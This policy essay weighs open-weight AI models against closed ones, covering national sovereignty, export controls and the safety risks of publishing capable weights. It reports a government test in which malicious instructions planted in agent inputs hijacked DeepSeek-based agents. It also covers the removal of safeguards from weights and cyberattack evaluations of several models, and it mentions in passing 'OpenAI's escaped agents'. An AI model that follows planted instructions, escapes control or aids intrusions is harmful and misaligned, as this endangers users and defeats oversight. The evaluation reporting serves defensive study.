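The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly users can lose access to a closed model. President Trump had asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of security testing before release. Anthropic then released Fable, a reportedly safer version of its model Mythos, without submitting it. The Commerce Department responded by barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using both models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions, which had made no exception for allies, after about three weeks of talks with the company.

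Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Suppliers elsewhere saw a marketing opportunity. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised customers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare says the timing was no coincidence. That is plausible for the announcements, but work on the models must have started earlier.

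The same order would not have stopped a ministry from running an open-weight model it had already downloaded. The ministry could have kept working through those three weeks with a model that was, by Epoch's estimate, about three months behind the best. The United States also had no legal tool for controlling published weights, as Cheung and Wang explain. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. A future law could stop American companies from publishing new weights, but it could not recall copies already abroad.

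### Chips and download sites

Local hosting requires chips, which are mostly American. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies the graphics chips for 45% of the 109 infrastructure projects in its index. It argues that a country building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

Dependence on a foreign cloud company is more urgent than dependence on foreign chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer in an afternoon, whereas chips in a government's own building will usually keep working for years after the last delivery. A chip embargo would hurt when the government needed spare parts or more capacity, or wanted to run a much larger model. That risk is real, since the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

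Buyers have few good alternatives to American chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production is limited. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, and that it supports chips from AMD and Intel. That lets a buyer avoid Nvidia, but Apple, AMD and Intel are also American.

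A few companies also control the download sites. Meta offers the weights of Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will own the main public library of open models as well as supplying the chips that many countries run them on. Ossowski expects European regulators to examine the deal. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has a strong reason to keep the library open, but less reason to make rival chips easy to use.

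Some software downloads model weights directly from Hugging Face, as Apple's does for Muse Spark Open, so a new installation may fail if the site is unavailable or has removed the model. Governments can guard against this cheaply. A ministry should store its own copy of the weights, the licence, the tokenizer and the software that runs the model, and check that it can install everything without an internet connection.

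### Behaviour that comes with the weights

A foreign developer's choices also still affect how a model behaves after download. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The center planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read, to see whether they would abandon the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American frontier models tested. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The evaluator belongs to a government that competes with China, and the tested models are now old, so other countries should not assume that these figures apply to current Chinese releases.

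But they can run similar tests themselves. A ministry could plant instructions in sample documents, ask about disputed territories in its own language, and repeat both tests on an American and a European model. Fine-tuning may correct some of the problems the ministry finds. Limiting which files and systems an agent can reach is a more reliable protection than fine-tuning if the agent is hijacked.

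Some Chinese scholars see this kind of influence as a benefit of open release. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, calls it "using technology to carry rules" and argues that countries that accept Chinese models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

### Spreading the dependence

Chatham House, a British think tank, considers it "significantly better" for middle powers to rely on foreign open-source models than on foreign proprietary ones, but says that models such as Llama and DeepSeek's may still create dependence. The events of June 2026 support its preference for open-source models.

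A country can reduce the remaining risk by using models from several suppliers. By January 2026, 23 national projects had disclosed their base models, listing 36 between them because several used more than one. Singapore, for example, has built versions of SEA-LION on both Alibaba's Qwen and Switzerland's Apertus. But American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of all disclosed bases, and a project that combines Meta's Llama with Google's Gemma is still exposed to US government decisions. *Open or closed AI?* (Jaipragas, 2026) argues that smaller states should not pick a side early, because both the United States and China have indicated that they would cut off access to frontier models.

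New suppliers have made it easier for countries to avoid picking a side. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Atlantic Council called it the strongest Western open-weight model then available but said it still trailed the best Chinese ones. France's Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so a country that avoids Chinese models still gives up some quality.

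CFG thinks Europe should accept that trade-off in some areas. It wants governments to direct some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement to European open-weight developers, so that Europe does not replace dependence on America with dependence on China. It acknowledges that Mistral's models lagged 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, an estimate that predates Large 4. It does not want Europe to rely on Mistral alone, and it would not require open models where closed ones are clearly better.

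A separate Lawfare essay compares open weights to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a competing Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power over it. The comparison is persuasive when a Chinese company supplies the model together with the cloud and hardware, as Huawei does when it markets DeepSeek in Africa. It is weaker for the weights alone, because a government can copy them and run them on another company's machines.

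In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees raised the same worry in a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If Congress or the administration adopts the recommendation, foreign companies that sell to the US government may also have to avoid Chinese models.

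Switching models would take years only for organisations that have built their products around one model's particular behaviour. A government can find out whether it has this problem by running each important service on a second model, from a different country, and recording what breaks and how long it takes to fix.

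## Weighing the safety risks of releasing capable weights

A supplier cannot take back open weights once they have been downloaded. This permanence makes them attractive to governments, but it is also the main safety objection to releasing them, because criminals can keep their copies too.

### The case against release

Once a developer posts a model's weights, anyone can share copies freely, and the developer cannot see how people use them. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for attacks, ban the attackers and fix safeguards that fail. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently give up these options when they release weights openly.

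Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can change the weights can remove that training. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards removed. Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by the same researchers, notes that Llama's terms prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used it for military purposes.

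The harm can also fall on a country that had no say in the release. A gang in one country could use a model from another to attack a hospital in a third.

Özcan and her colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations want developers to prove that a capable model is safe before they release it. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open weights pose special risks but wants the United States to build safer open models rather than leave open-weight development to China.

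All of these arguments depend on how much a model helps an attacker. If it helps no more than a search engine does, it does not matter much that nobody can recall its weights.

### Zuckerberg's reply

Zuckerberg answered the objection in his July 2024 essay by separating unintentional harm from deliberate misuse. According to TIME, he expected open models to cause less unintentional harm because more people can examine and improve them, as with open source software. For deliberate misuse, he expected companies and governments with large amounts of computing power to keep smaller attackers in check.

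Outside scrutiny has value, and AISI has a team whose safety research partly depends on having a model's weights. But flaws in published weights are harder to fix than flaws in software. A software maintainer can send a fix to every user, while a model developer can only release a new version and hope that people switch. Users can also introduce flaws by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards in ways that standard tests don't detect.

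Even for software, openness now helps attackers more than it used to. Mozilla publishes fixes to the Firefox browser's code before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim would have had to click only once.

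Zuckerberg's point that China could steal closed models anyway is reasonable if the aim is to keep a model from the Chinese government. But a spy agency that stole a closed model's weights would probably keep them to itself, whereas publishing the weights gives them to everyone, including ransomware gangs.

His claim about large institutions is harder to judge, because it depends on how good open models are at attacking and how long defenders have to prepare.

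### What open models can do in a cyberattack

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the agencies gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code and asked it to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

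The other test was a simulated attack on a small company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, in April, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, followed within about four months. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, since it had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

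Closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a harder network with stronger security and no planted route. Both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody can download these two models, so for now OpenAI can enforce safeguards on their users.

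### What Moonshot gained by removing hacking material

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. The model had become better at hacking as training continued, which the company traced to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

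Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model was given source code, a short hint and three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The table combines Maier's account with results from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
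| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one version to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solved four tasks in five, probably because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has most of the skills needed to exploit them. These figures come from Moonshot's private test, which outsiders cannot repeat. They are still unusually good evidence, because few developers publish results with and without a safety measure.

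Moonshot's stated principle is that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. The company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That may be true of hacking, but the margin is smaller for general ability.

### How long defenders have

The delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay by finding the first day on which a public closed model had reached the open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

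Other estimates of the gap are longer, especially for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap also depends on whether the test questions are public, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

| Estimate | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
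| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The hacking estimates are the most relevant for planning. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open models take four to seven months to match it, a model able to break into AISI's hardest test network could become available for anyone to download between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could happen sooner, since GPT-6 Astra was already available in October. It could also take longer, because AISI warns that past delays do not show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed ones.

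The delay makes Zuckerberg's claim about large institutions more plausible for some countries than for others. Organisations with access to the best closed models can find their own weaknesses months before attackers have an open model of the same strength. A government without that access has to defend itself with the same models its attackers use. In June 2026, the United States showed it could cut off every foreign user at once.

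Computing power gives defenders less of an advantage than Zuckerberg expected, because attacks are cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. Defenders must also fix every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one.

Hugging Face's Delangue is more optimistic. After his company used an open model to fight off OpenAI's escaped agents, he argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, many of which struggle to install ordinary software updates. Hugging Face has many AI engineers, so its success is weak evidence of how a typical public body would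 cope.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, since much laboratory work depends on manual skill that is hard to learn from text.

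But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and it did not test whether AI helps trained biologists. It also used models from mid-2025. If open models trail closed ones by three or four months, the best open models in December 2026 are about a year ahead of those the novices used. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. That is a good reason to repeat the trial with current models before relying on its result, though it does not prove that a novice could now do the work. Meta had a similar concern when it withheld Muse Spark.

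### National models and frontier models

Most national models add very little to these risks. Switzerland's Apertus, for example, was well behind the best models when it was released. Someone planning an attack would choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already free to download, so the release of Apertus gives them no new capability. The same is true of Latam-GPT and BgGPT. Their developers should still repeat basic safety tests after fine-tuning, mainly to protect their own users.

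Frontier models are more useful to a state than weaker models because they can do long software projects, analyse large collections of documents and find flaws in government systems. Attackers want the same skills, and Moonshot's experiment suggests that developers cannot easily separate the helpful uses from the harmful ones. A ministry does not make the world less safe by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, since the file is already public. But a government whose strategy depends on a steady supply of such models also depends on releases that could help its attackers.

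The size of these models offers some protection. Kimi K3 needs at least 11 high-end chips, which few criminals own, although they may be able to rent them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year, so this protection does not last long.

### Release rules and what they would cost

Under unrestricted release, developers publish whatever they like. More than 150 companies come close to asking for this in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The signatories include Meta, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed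 models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They warn against "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

That last demand is hard to reconcile with their concession. If nobody can recall a released model, a government that waits for demonstrated harm will be too late to do anything about that model. The argument about defenders is stronger, particularly for countries that cannot count on access to closed American models.

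Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a different case in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude has to trust a company that may hand her questions to a government. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, nobody else sees them, and she does not need a credit card from an approved bank. The benefit is real, but it depends on models small enough for a laptop, and Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need. A rule that delayed only the largest models would do the dissident little harm at first, though it might later slow the improvement of small ones.

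Özcan and colleagues propose release in stages. Evaluators would test each model, and more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. It delayed the release, trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, and published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. One developer's caution therefore achieves little unless its competitors follow the same rules.

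Governments have not agreed on any such rules. In July 2026 the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, including the United States and China, endorsed open source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones. The Kimi K3 tests show that a review can be quick. Moonshot opened its service on 16 July, the British and American institutes reported their results on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. But neither institute had the authority to make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the release.

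Staged release could also undermine sovereignty. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. If an American or Chinese company did the verifying, a smaller state would again need a foreign supplier's permission. A fixed delay would be better for such a state, because everyone would get the weights in the end.

Filtering training data removes some dangerous knowledge instead of only teaching the model to refuse, and a country can still download and run the model. Judging by Moonshot's results, filtering is worth doing but far from enough for a model that is already strong at coding. It may work better in biology, where the dangerous material is more specialised, but Moonshot did not test this.

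A ban would be the most damaging option for countries that rely on open weights. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement one and how it would affect digital sovereignty. If the United States alone banned new releases, Chinese developers could continue, and Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work would probably not slow them. Brookings opposes an American ban on Chinese models, which it expects would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. If both the United States and China stopped new releases, governments could keep running their existing models but would have to turn to Mistral, South Korean companies or public projects such as Apertus for better ones.

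Testing before release, with a delay for models that do much better than anything already public, seems the best of these options. It would leave nearly all national models unaffected and give defenders more time, but it would require China's cooperation, which no small state can secure by itself. In the months it has, a small state can install security updates faster, since the Firefox attacks worked only on users who had not yet received the fix. It can also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.
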